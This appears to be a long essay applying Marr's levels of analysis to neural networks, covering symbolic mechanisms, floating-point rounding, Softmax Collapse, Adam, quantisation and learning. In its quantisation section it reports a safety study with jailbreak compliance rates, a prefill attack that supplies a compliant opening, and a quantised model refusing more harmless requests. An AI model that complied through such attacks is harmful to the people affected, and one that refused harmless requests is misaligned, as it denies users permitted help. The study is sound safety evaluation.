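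Griffiths and colleagues argue that networks now do things that once seemed to require symbols. Large language models combine familiar ideas in new ways, and about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure found in no sentence of its training data. Networks also learn from few examples after training on many small learning problems, which is called meta-learning. People, meanwhile, are less systematic than symbolic models predict. Griffiths and colleagues therefore think that the traditional evidence no longer favours symbols at the algorithmic level. They do not claim that networks match human thinking or that symbols are irrelevant.

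Their argument that systematic behaviour does not require a symbolic algorithm works only if the networks that behave systematically lack such an algorithm. The attention heads in Llama 3 70B suggest that some networks may have one. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that a better understanding of how networks implement symbolic systems could support symbols at the algorithmic level. Two of the five, Thomas McCoy and Taylor Webb, also helped to write the studies of tensor products and symbolic heads, which provide some of this understanding.

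The division by level also had critics long before the proposal. Rogers and McClelland (2008), in *A simple model from a powerful framework that spans levels of analysis*, compared their networks with probabilistic models built from structured hypotheses and argued that the two approaches disagree at all of Marr's levels, including about what the mind is trying to compute. If they are right, we cannot simply assign symbolic models to the computational level and networks to the algorithmic one.

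Language models raise a further question about which problem the symbols describe. Griffiths and colleagues point out that networks train on data from symbolic systems, such as language, mathematics and computer code. This works well for code, because a program with broken syntax will not run, so nearly all published code obeys the rules. It works less well for everyday reasoning, because an ideal predictor of human text would reproduce people's lapses in logic and their incoherent judgments of probability.

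Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that people learn language from an estimated 10 to 100 million words, while large language models use trillions. Models trained on human amounts of text are much less impressive. A network that needs at least 10,000 times as much data as a person may have learned similar behaviour in a different way, so its algorithm is weak evidence about the human one.

### Inputs on which the accounts disagree

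Experiments can sometimes show whether a symbolic account of a particular network and task is accurate. Researchers have to find inputs for which the symbolic account and a rival account predict different errors, and make the predictions before running the network. Correct answers rarely help distinguish the two accounts, because both were designed to explain them.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) created such inputs by controlling the training data. They trained small networks on the ABA and ABB puzzles, with one example in each prompt. In some training sets, half of the words appeared only as A and the other half only as B. A network could then infer the rule from the third word without comparing it with the others. For example, if "river" appeared only as B, a puzzle whose third word was "river" had to follow ABB.

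At test time Li and Webb reversed the groups. In "river, lamp, river", "river" used to be a B but now plays the part of A. A network that compares words will still recognise ABA and answer with the first word of the unfinished example, while one that relies on the old associations will infer ABB and answer with the second. Every network did well on prompts like those in its training data. With a vocabulary of only 100 words, networks trained entirely on words with fixed parts failed the reversed test, while those trained on words with no fixed part generalised well. Networks with a much larger vocabulary passed regardless of the proportion of words with fixed parts.

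Failing the reversed test is strong evidence against the symbolic account, but passing does not prove it, because a network could pass using a cruder rule that never compares identical words. It could choose the word in the unfinished example that belongs to the same group as the third word, which gives the right answer before and after the reversal. A prompt whose two final words came from the same group would show whether the network uses this rule.

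Li and Webb therefore intervened as well. They calculated the average difference between activations at the third word under the two rules and added it to the activations for new prompts. If the network stores the rule as a variable, its answer should switch to the one the other rule would give. The table shows how often this happened.

| What varied | Less diverse training data | More diverse training data |
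|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Share of words with a fixed part | 100%: near 0% | 0%: 98% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 words: 0% | 500 words or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |

The networks with few training examples had not learned to generalise, so their low figure is weak evidence about which algorithm a successful network uses. With a vocabulary of 100 words and two rules, networks solved new puzzles but their answers rarely switched. The same networks' answers began to switch after much longer training, which suggests that the networks replaced a statistical solution with a more symbolic one. A correct symbolic description of a network may therefore be wrong for an earlier version of it that scores just as well on ordinary puzzles.

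Plain MLPs, which have no attention heads, also switched in 100% of cases when the vocabulary was large. The variable evidently does not depend on attention, although Li and Webb have not worked out how an MLP implements it. Their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, these transformers applied the rule by rotating the representations of the two final words so that the correct one ended up where the output layer would read it. Llama 3 70B and these small transformers therefore use the same variable but perform different steps on it.

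Researchers cannot control the training data of a finished language model in this way, but they could use the information about particular words that remains in Llama's symbolic heads. If the model runs the symbolic procedure with random noise, its mistakes should not depend on which words fill A and B. If the leftover information is part of the procedure, mistakes should cluster on particular words, and researchers should be able to use that information to predict which puzzles the model will get wrong. If removing it corrects those mistakes, an algorithmic account of the model has to include it, as Smolensky would expect. If the mistakes remain and are spread evenly over the words, the symbolic account is sufficient and the errors belong to the implementational level.

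## Numerical and hardware details that change what a network does

Level independence is the claim that one can explain a system at one level without knowing the details of the levels below. Marr thought this was largely true. Poggio illustrates it with a software engineer, who does not need to know the hardware in great detail. Researchers can leave a network's small errors to the implementational level only if the levels are independent.

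Neural networks allow a direct test of it. Researchers can change the number format, the chip or the order of additions while leaving everything else alone, and check whether the higher-level explanation still predicts what the network does. Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, doubts that anyone can develop and evaluate a theory strictly within one level, and suggests looking for discrepancies between levels and explaining why they occur. In neural networks, a detail of the medium can cause a discrepancy in at least three ways:

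- It can add noise to the outputs. The explanation stays correct on average but does not predict each output exactly.
- It can change what the network learns. A correct account of the training problem then leads to wrong predictions about the finished network.
- It can become a step of the algorithm. An account that omits the detail then describes a procedure the network does not follow.

### How computers round

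Computers usually store numbers in floating point, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that gives the scale. One format can therefore hold both very large and very small numbers, but the sum of a large and a small number may need more digits than the format has. With three decimal digits, 1230 + 23.4 gives 1250 instead of 1253.4. The double-precision format keeps about 16 decimal digits, so a computer that uses it finds that

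$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

In the first calculation, the 0.1 is lost when the computer adds it to 10²⁰, and the later subtraction can't bring it back. The total therefore depends on how the computer groups the additions, which breaks one of the rules that Marr matched to shopping. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) demonstrates this with eight numbers that should add up to zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

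### One prompt, eighty answers

At temperature zero, a language model always outputs the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. In practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that the text varies because graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers on many cores at once, in an order that depends on which core finishes first. Generating text does not require additions of that kind, and when the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

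The same request can produce different outputs because the batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together, varies. The software divides long sums among the cores differently depending on the batch size, which can change how the results are rounded. Suppose it has to add 1000, 4 and 4 with three significant digits. A single core working from left to right gets 1004, which rounds to 1000, and then gets 1000 again. If a second core adds the two 4s first, the total is 1008, which rounds to 1010. Every step is deterministic, but the differences look random to users because they can't see how many other people are using the server.

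The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero, and got 80 different completions of 1,000 tokens each. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Once two outputs differ by a token, the model is continuing from different words, so a tiny difference in a sum can lead to a quite different paragraph.

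This noise does little harm to a higher-level explanation. Rounding moves each score very slightly, so it can only change the choice of token when the two best tokens are almost tied. An account of the network's probabilities remains accurate to several digits, though a prediction of the exact text may fail. Engineers can remove the noise by keeping the order of addition the same for every batch size. This change made all 1,000 texts identical, but a test with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports deterministic output from another widely used serving program.

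The same noise can matter more when developers train on a model's outputs. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's answers and another updates its weights, and the usual method assumes that both assign the same probabilities to the same text. Rounding makes these probabilities differ slightly. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems without correcting for this, the reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the lab either reweighted each answer by the ratio of the two probabilities or made the two programs agree to the last bit. The lab compared only three runs, too few to show how often such collapses occur.

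### Rounding that stops a network from generalising

Networks that learn modular addition often memorise their training examples first and generalise to new ones only much later. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. Grokking often fails to happen unless training includes weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this failure partly to a rounding error.

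The error occurs in softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. Let *m* be the margin, the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds the combined scores of all the others:

$$m = z_{\text{right}} - \ln\sum_{j\neq \text{right}} e^{z_j}, \qquad P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \ln(1+e^{-m})$$

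As the network becomes more confident, the margin *m* grows and *e*⁻ᵐ shrinks, until it is too small to change the result when the computer adds it to 1. The probability of the right answer then rounds to exactly 1, and the loss and the gradient that would raise that answer's score further both round to exactly 0. In a format with *p* binary digits of precision, this happens at a margin of about *p* ln 2. The common 32-bit format has 24 binary digits of precision, so its limit is about 16.6. The scores 9, −9 and −9 have a margin of 18 − ln 2, or about 17.3, so standard code returns a loss of zero for them.

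Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse. The margin keeps growing because a network that already classifies every training example correctly can reduce its loss by scaling up all its scores, without changing any of its answers. They trained small networks without weight decay on addition modulo 113 and counted the examples affected. Generalisation stopped when the collapse began. This happened earlier with 32-bit than with 64-bit softmax, and earliest with 16-bit. It also happened earlier with smaller training sets.

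They also intervened directly, because timing alone would not show that the rounding was responsible. Setting the right answer's gradient to zero by hand stopped generalisation in much the same way. Replacing softmax with a function that grows linearly instead of exponentially let the networks generalise without weight decay, where before they had stayed at chance on new examples. Higher precision only postponed the problem, and with the smallest training set even 64-bit networks failed.

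A later paper from Google DeepMind isolates the arithmetic even more cleanly. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, point out that the gradient for the right answer can be written in two ways:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}-1 \;=\; -\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The two sides are mathematically equal. Standard code uses the left side, which rounds to zero. The right side never subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so it stays accurate up to a margin of about 88. The table compares two kinds of network that learned addition modulo 31 with weight decay. Their training differed only in how the code calculated the loss.

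| Number format | Digits of precision (binary) | Margin at which the gradient vanishes | Test accuracy, standard formula | Test accuracy, rewritten formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 (16-bit) | 8 | 5.5 | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| 32-bit | 24 | 16.6 | 94.3% | 100.0% |
| 64-bit | 53 | 36.7 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Without weight decay, the damage can be much worse. On the task *a*² + *b*² modulo 97, both versions reached 61% accuracy on new examples. The standard version then hit the 32-bit limit and dropped to 23%, while the rewritten version rose to 85%.

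The drop happens because rounding interacts with the training rule Adam. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. While the gradients are almost zero, the estimate shrinks. When a few examples fall back below the limit, their gradients return to full size and Adam divides them by a very small number, so the weights jump.

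With weight decay, the margin settles near ln(1/ε), which is 18.4 for the default ε of 10⁻⁸ and 16.1 for 10⁻⁷. Only 18.4 exceeds the 32-bit limit, so a network trained with ε = 10⁻⁷ avoids the jumps.

Barron and colleagues gave a student network exactly the same weights as its teacher, then trained it to imitate the teacher. The two networks already matched, so the student's weights should not have changed. In 16-bit arithmetic, however, rounding produced a small false gradient, which Adam amplified until the student's weights drifted from the teacher's and its accuracy fell.

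Someone who fully knew the training problem, the architecture and the training rule would predict that both formulas produce the same network, and would sometimes be wrong. The networks that stay at chance on new pairs must also use a different procedure from those that generalise. But this evidence comes from small networks trained long after they have memorised a small dataset. Barron and colleagues say that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training, so these results are no reason to suspect Softmax Collapse every time a language model fails to generalise.

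### Coordinates that should not matter

Adam's arithmetic also affects what a network learns, even without rounding. Every layer of a transformer reads from the residual stream and writes to it through weight matrices. Rotating the stream and adjusting those matrices to match would leave the network's outputs unchanged, just as a change to a key matrix can be offset in the query matrix. No single entry should therefore be special. With 1,280 entries, a feature of size 1 pointing in a random direction contributes only about 0.03 to each.

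Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that in a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the residual stream's 1,280 entries reached extreme values. They measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common. The activations' kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the extreme values lined up with the individual entries.

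The evidence is against rounding as the reason that individual entries of the residual stream are special, although rounding could make it useful for a network to keep large and small features in separate entries. When Elhage and colleagues rotated a finished model, its loss changed by much less than it does between two training runs with different random starting points. They also trained models that rotated the activations whenever a layer read from or wrote to the stream. These models performed as well as the original, and the entries of their residual streams were no longer special. By elimination, they tentatively attributed the special entries to the Adam optimizer.

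Adam scales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (4, 3). On its first step, Adam divides each number by its own size and moves in the direction (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves straight along the gradient, which is the direction (4, 3) in the old axes. Plain gradient descent moves along the gradient in both cases.

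In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter language model on children's stories with Adam and with gradient descent. The kurtosis of the residual stream rose more than 100 above the value for a normal distribution with Adam, but stayed near that value with gradient descent. Both models reached the same loss, although gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps. When a researcher finds that a feature lies along one entry of the residual stream, that alignment may therefore be an effect of Adam that the prediction problem cannot explain.

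Adam can also change the function that a network learns. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained transformers that initially computed exactly the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The copies remained equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%.

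On a simpler task, nine optimisers were used to reconstruct a 40 × 40 table of numbers from incomplete measurements that many tables would fit. The four that do not depend on the choice of axes all came closer to the true table than any of the five that do. Here the optimiser affects which solution the network reaches among many that fit the data equally well. An algorithmic account of the finished network has to describe that solution, so the choice of optimiser affects the account, even though Hamrick and Mohamed reasonably put the optimiser at the implementational level for their learning system.

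### Underflow as a computation

Sometimes the implementation performs one of the algorithm's steps. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) presents an example that was built on purpose. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant. Any stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer, which is why ordinary networks put a nonlinear function between the layers.

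Floating-point arithmetic is not quite linear. The smallest positive normal number in the 32-bit format, min, is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. Some software sets any smaller result to zero, which is called underflow. Let *a* = 0.4 min, *b* = 0.5 min and *c* = 1/min. In exact arithmetic, (*a* + *b*) × *c* and *a* × *c* + *b* × *c* both equal 0.9. With underflow, the first gives 0 because the sum *a* + *b* is set to zero before it is multiplied by *c*, while the second still gives 0.9.

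OpenAI built a network of three linear layers to recognise handwritten digits, and scaled its activations down until they were close to this limit. The usual training method did not help, because the software that calculates gradients assumes the layers are linear. OpenAI instead used evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that work better. The network classified 96.7% of new digits correctly when trained this way, compared with 92% when trained by the usual method.

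This network sets small numbers to zero between its three matrix multiplications, so a description that lists only the multiplications would be wrong. In exact arithmetic, the same weights would compute a single linear function. Marr's scheme still applies, because the algorithm just has one more step, "set to zero anything smaller than 2⁻¹²⁶ in magnitude", and any machine that performed this step could run it, whether by rounding or by design. But the example shows that one cannot always infer the algorithm from the architecture. There is no evidence that ordinary networks use underflow in this way, and their activations are normally nowhere near 10⁻³⁸.

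### Rounding the weights

Quantisation is a much more common change of medium. Developers typically train and test a model with 16 bits per weight, but many people run copies with 4 bits per weight on laptops and phones. Each weight in such a copy has one of sixteen values, multiplied by a scale that it shares with a group of other weights. The copy takes up about a quarter of the space and is nearly as capable.

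Whether a 4-bit copy still refuses the same requests is less certain. Some earlier audits found fewer refusals, while others found little change or more refusals. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their quantised copies. He first tested 8-bit copies, which assigned practically the same probabilities to reference text as the originals. Even so, at most 35% of their replies to harmful requests matched the originals word for word, and the judgement of whether the model had complied changed for 3% to 10% of the prompts. These changes went in both directions, so the overall rates barely moved. This resembles the effect of batch size, and it means that a changed reply to one prompt is weak evidence about the effect of quantisation.

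The 4-bit copies of two models did change systematically, in opposite directions. Kaya gave the models 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's refusals. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them, and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm. In another test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply for the model to continue. Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content in 18.0% of cases, and its 4-bit copy in 24.2%. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

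Any change to the weights of the same size might have had these effects. To find out, Kaya took the rounding error, the difference between the 4-bit and the original weights, and made altered versions of it:

- Shuffled copies of the error, and random noise of the same size, moved the models by up to several points in either direction but by close to zero on average.
- The error with its sign reversed moved behaviour the opposite way.
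- Larger and smaller copies of the error changed behaviour roughly in proportion to their size. At half its size, the error left Llama's likelihood almost unchanged, but the model already complied 5.8 points less often.

The shifts therefore depend on the specific pattern of rounding, which is why the number of bits predicts them poorly. A popular 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, shifted neither model, while another format with the same number of bits per weight did shift Qwen2.5-3B. Loss of capability also predicts the shifts poorly, since the format that reduced likelihood the most barely changed Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies.

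Rounding the weights after training does not change what the network learned, and it is unlikely to give the network a new algorithm. Kaya reports that earlier researchers found the direction in activation space that controls refusal to be nearly identical before and after some kinds of quantisation. So the algorithmic account of refusal may remain broadly right even when the refusal rate changes by ten percentage points. However, that account does not predict which quantised copies will behave differently. The rounding error in the 4-bit copy pushed activations along the refusal direction, but so did the errors in copies whose behaviour stayed the same.

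These findings cover three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They also depend on the labeling method. On Qwen2.5-3B, the automatic judge found an increase of 6.2 points, while human labels gave 19.4, with a wide interval of 6 to 33. The paper's author did all the human labeling.

### Tokenisation

A tokeniser is the program that divides text into tokens, and developers normally fix its vocabulary before they train the network. It looks like a technical detail, yet one can defend placing it at any of Marr's levels:

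- It is part of the problem. The network's input and output are tokens, so the function it computes, and the one that training rewards, is defined over tokens and not over letters.
- It is a representation, like decimal or binary notation. If "Dursleys" arrives as "Durs" and "leys", the network can easily detect a repeated name but has no direct access to the letters.
- It is a feature of the medium. Developers use tokens of several letters mostly to save computation, and the user who types a question about a text does not care how a program cuts it up.

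The tokeniser's level of analysis depends on which system one is explaining. For the network alone, tokens are the input, so Bricken and colleagues' explanation of the base64 digit feature could rely on the tokeniser and still be computational. For the whole system that takes in text and returns text, the tokeniser is one of the parts, and its way of dividing words is a choice of representation. An engineer who wants to run the system faster may reasonably treat the tokeniser as implementation, but only if other ways of dividing the text would lead to the same behaviour.

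In one experiment, Prieto and colleagues changed only how a network receives the numbers in modular addition, leaving the function to be learned the same. The usual encoding gives each number 113 entries, one of them 1 and the rest 0. When the researchers instead gave each number a random string of 14 binary digits, the networks no longer memorised first and generalised later. Accuracy on training examples and new examples rose together, without weight decay. The experiment used a small network and did not test the tokenisation of text, but it shows that the form of the input can determine how a network learns. A claim that a language model can or cannot count letters, for instance, should specify the tokeniser as well as the model.

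### When an explanation may ignore the medium

Level independence is best treated as an approximation. A higher-level explanation can leave out the medium if its predictions stay within a stated margin of error in every medium where it will be used. The margin has to be set for a particular quantity, because the same change can be negligible for one quantity and serious for another. For the prompt about Feynman, varying the batch size changed each token's probability only slightly but produced 80 different texts.

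For some details, we can calculate in advance where a simpler account stops working. An account of learning that assumes exact arithmetic is safe with standard 32-bit softmax while margins stay below 16.6, and in bf16 while they stay below 5.5. Describing a layer as linear is safe when its activations are much larger than 10⁻³⁸. Rumelhart and McClelland's comparison with Newtonian mechanics fully applies in these cases, because the limits of the simpler account are known.

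Nobody can calculate such a limit for quantisation, so researchers have to choose a margin and test whether the quantised model stays within it. Kaya treats two versions of a model as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lies entirely within 5 percentage points of zero. Llama-3.2-3B's rate of complying with jailbreaks was 1.3 points lower in the 8-bit copy than in the original (95% interval for the difference −3.8 to +1.0), so an explanation that predicts this rate can leave out 8-bit rounding. The rate was 10.3 points lower in the 4-bit copy (−14.0 to −6.2), so the explanation has to be tied to a particular copy. A 15-point margin would include this 4-bit copy, but a prediction of 45% would then allow anything from 30% to 60%, and another 4-bit format, with a rate 16.0 points lower, would still fall outside. Researchers therefore need to compare a quantised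 copy with the original before applying the original's safety test results to it.

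## Learning as a further level of explanation

Marr's three levels describe a system as it is now. In 2012, Poggio argued that they leave out how the system came to be that way. Softmax Collapse and the special entries that Adam creates in the residual stream, for example, both arise during training, so someone who studied only the finished network could find them but not their cause.

### Poggio's proposal and two replies

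Poggio found it surprising that Marr's levels left out learning, because Marr's early theories were about memory. He thought Marr would have corrected this if he had lived longer. Poggio's revised list has five levels. From the top, they are evolution, learning and development, computation, algorithms, and circuits and hardware. He wrote that one could even argue that describing a learning algorithm and its built-in assumptions is deeper and more useful than describing what it learns. By then, engineers had trained vision systems for cars, and some researchers concluded that an account of learning was all the explanation they needed. Poggio considered this an oversimplification, but not completely wrong. He still held that a full understanding requires every level.

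Poggio's theory of the visual cortex explains a feature of the adult brain by how it makes learning easier. He estimated that one object can produce at least 100 million distinguishable images as it shifts, turns and changes size, while people can tell apart only about 100 to 1,000 types of dog. Someone learning to recognise dogs therefore gains far more from cancelling out the viewpoint than from cancelling out differences between breeds. Poggio conjectured that the cortex has many layers because layers can learn to cancel out the viewpoint, after which one example of a face may be enough to recognise it again. An account of adult vision alone would miss this reason for the layers.

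The paper ends with replies from two colleagues. Joel Leibo asked how learning differs from evolution, which looks like one particular learning algorithm. If that is the only difference, both belong at Marr's algorithmic level. Leibo also could not see how anyone could describe a complex system completely at the "learning" level, and thought that adding it would change what "level" means. Keith Nishihara suggested instead that learning has three levels of its own: a mathematical theory of learning, particular learning algorithms, and the brain mechanisms that carry them out. These are in addition to the three levels of the ability being learned, such as stereoscopic vision.

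The table applies Nishihara's suggestion to a language model with induction heads.

| Level | The training process | The finished network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Find weights that make the next token in a large body of text probable | After A B … A, make B more probable, because text repeats itself |
| Algorithmic | Calculate the gradient for a batch of text, then update the weights with Adam | Record beside each token which token preceded it, and find the record that matches the current token |
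| Implementational | The number format, the chips and the order of additions during training | A previous-token head, an induction head and the residual stream between them |

This arrangement resolves one of the disagreements about where the levels fall in machine learning. Hamrick and Mohamed called Q-learning an algorithm, which is part of a training process, while Davies and Khakzar use "algorithmic" for features and circuits, which are part of a finished network. The arrangement also clearly places Softmax Collapse as an effect of training's implementational level on the finished network's algorithm.

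Leibo is right that learning is not a level in Marr's sense. Marr's levels are different questions about one system, and a training run is a different system, whose output is the network. Nishihara's version preserves Marr's meaning and still includes everything Poggio wanted to add. The idea of a further level has lasted, though. CBMM's *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio*, a page about a recent interview, calls learning Poggio's "crucial fourth level". Whether learning is called a level does not affect whether an account of it is more useful than an account of what a system has learned.

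### The recipe as the explanation

Developers specify a neural network by choosing an objective, a learning rule (the procedure that changes the weights) and an architecture. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2019 that neuroscientists should pay more attention to the same three components in brains. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a paper about altered states of consciousness, lists training data as a fourth. It also describes a large comparison in which networks with very different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations almost equally well. A network's match to the brain is therefore weak evidence that the brain learned in the same way.

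Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that, at least for now, the best understanding people have of a network is the recipe for building and training it. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand that code. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights. Lillicrap and Kording think that people understand only what they can describe compactly. Three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable at tic-tac-toe, although 255,168 games are possible. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well, and researchers could not readily compress image-recognition networks to fewer than about 100,000 parameters.

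Lillicrap and Kording trace the difficulty to the complexity of the world. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that they are red in a famous song. None of these facts follows from a simpler principle, so a system that knows them has to store them. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable, but each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. Lillicrap and Kording expect good models only where the world is simple, as it is for the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves.

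The main objection is that the code is compact because it leaves out the data. The same hundred lines can produce a network that recognises dogs or one that recognises tumours, so they cannot explain the difference between the two. Davies and Khakzar's objection to explanations that stop at the forward pass applies here too. Adding the data completes the recipe, but someone usually has to run it to find out what it produces. Marr made this complaint about the artificial intelligence programs of his time. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) similarly notes that researchers can know every connection in an artificial network, its learning rule and its entire training history, and still have to ask what it would mean to understand it.

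Lillicrap and Kording accept that somebody may eventually find compact descriptions of trained networks. Their proposed test is whether such a description would let people write a network directly instead of training it. The sine waves that McCracken and colleagues fitted to trained neurons come close to passing this test for modular addition, since they could usually replace the neurons without loss of accuracy. But modular addition is a regular problem that does not require memorising facts about objects, so one would expect it to have a compact description.

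### Memorising and generalising

The training recipe would explain much more if researchers could predict which solution it produces without running it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) attempts this for small transformers that learn in context.

One of their tasks uses urns of coloured balls. They filled a number of urns at random, and made each training sequence by drawing balls from one of them. The number of urns, which they call task diversity, ranged from 4 to 4,096. A network can forecast the next ball well in two ways, and each is a posterior predictive for a different set of hypotheses:

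- The memorising predictor considers only the urns in the training data. It works out which of them the sequence probably came from and averages their forecasts.
- The generalising predictor considers every possible urn. For two colours, if every share of red is equally likely beforehand, its forecast for red is (reds + 1)/(draws + 2).

Suppose training used only two urns, one 80% red and the other 20% red. After five red draws, the odds are 1,024 to 1 (4⁵ to 1) in favour of the first urn, so the memorising predictor gives red a probability of 0.80, while the generalising predictor gives it 6/7, or 0.86.

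| Balls drawn so far | Memorising forecast for red | Generalising forecast for red |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 red | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 5 red | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 52 red and 48 blue | 0.80 | 0.52 |

On the two training urns, the memorising predictor is always at least as good, and after five reds its average loss is lower by about 0.012 nats. But it can be badly wrong on a new urn. An urn that is half red could easily produce 52 reds in 100 draws. The four extra reds would then lead the memorising predictor to odds of 256 to 1 in favour of the 80% urn, because it gives no probability to an urn that is half red.

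Wurgaft and colleagues built the same pair of predictors for two other tasks. In linear regression, the network has to infer the hidden weights that connect paired inputs and outputs. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, a standard method for estimating these weights, and the memorising predictor averages over the weights used in training. In classification, the generalising predictor copies the label of the most similar item in the prompt, and the memorising predictor uses the label from training.

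The outputs of trained networks resembled those of the memorising predictor when training used few tasks, and those of the generalising predictor when it used many. At intermediate numbers of tasks, the networks first came close to the generalising predictor and later moved towards the memorising one. Earlier researchers had found that the ability to handle new tasks can fade with more training, and called it transient.

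The training objective alone cannot explain why a network generalises before it memorises, because the memorising predictor almost always has the lower loss on the training tasks.

### The trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the shift by treating training itself as Bayesian inference, in which the two hypotheses are the memorising predictor *M* and the generalising predictor *G*. Training sequences provide evidence for one or the other, and the network starts with a preference for whichever is simpler. The log-odds in favour of memorising are

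$$\eta=\ln\frac{P(\text{data}\mid M)}{P(\text{data}\mid G)}+\ln\frac{P(M)}{P(G)}.$$

The evidence in the first term comes from the loss, because a predictor's loss on a sequence is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives that sequence. If *M*'s average loss is lower than *G*'s by Δ*L*, each sequence shifts the log-odds towards *M* by Δ*L* on average. An ideal learner would get this much evidence from each of the *N* training steps, but networks improve more slowly as training goes on. The gap between their loss and its final value typically shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*<sup>α</sup>. Adding up terms that shrink at this rate over *N* steps gives a total proportional to *N*<sup>1−α</sup>, so Wurgaft and colleagues count the evidence from *N* steps as γ*N*<sup>1−α</sup> sequences.

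The second term comes from complexity. Let *K* be the length of the shortest program that implements a predictor. The network's initial preference for a predictor is proportional to 2 to the power −*K*<sup>β</sup>, so a longer program starts with a lower probability. Nobody can calculate *K* exactly. The researchers wrote each predictor as a Python program, added any tables it needs, compressed the result in four ways and took the smallest file. The memorising program has to include a table of all *D* training urns, so it grows with task diversity. Putting the two terms together gives

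$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)\;-\;\ln 2\,\big(K_M(D)^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

The predicted output is a mixture of the two forecasts, with weight 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−η</sup>) on the memorising one. Three parameters must be fitted to the network's behaviour. The parameter α sets how quickly extra training loses its value as evidence, β sets how strongly the network is biased towards simple solutions, and γ scales the evidence from every training step.

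Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.5, γ is 1, Δ*L* is 0.01 nats and the complexity term is 3. After 10,000 steps, the evidence is √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, so η is −2 and memorising has a weight of 12%. The weight reaches 50% after 90,000 steps and 88% after 250,000. In the example with two urns and five reds, the forecast would fall from 0.85 to 0.81 between steps 10,000 and 250,000. If more urns doubled the complexity term, the weight would reach 50% after 360,000 steps instead of 90,000. More urns also reduce Δ*L*, because a large enough collection of urns resembles the set of all possible urns. If Δ*L* were halved as well, the weight would reach 50% after 1.44 million steps.

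The researchers fitted the three numbers to network outputs for 80% of the combinations of training time and task diversity, and kept the other 20% for testing. Each set of three numbers covered many stages of 11 training runs, and they repeated the fit for 72 such collections of runs with different network widths, sequence lengths and task sizes. The formula predicted the networks' outputs on both fitted and held-out combinations. Its average *R*² was 0.97 for linear regression, its average rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns, and its average agreement with the networks on classification was 0.92. The predicted weight on memorising also matched a separate measure of how close each network was to the memorising predictor, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. An earlier method, which fits the weight separately for each combination, can need more than 900 numbers instead of three.

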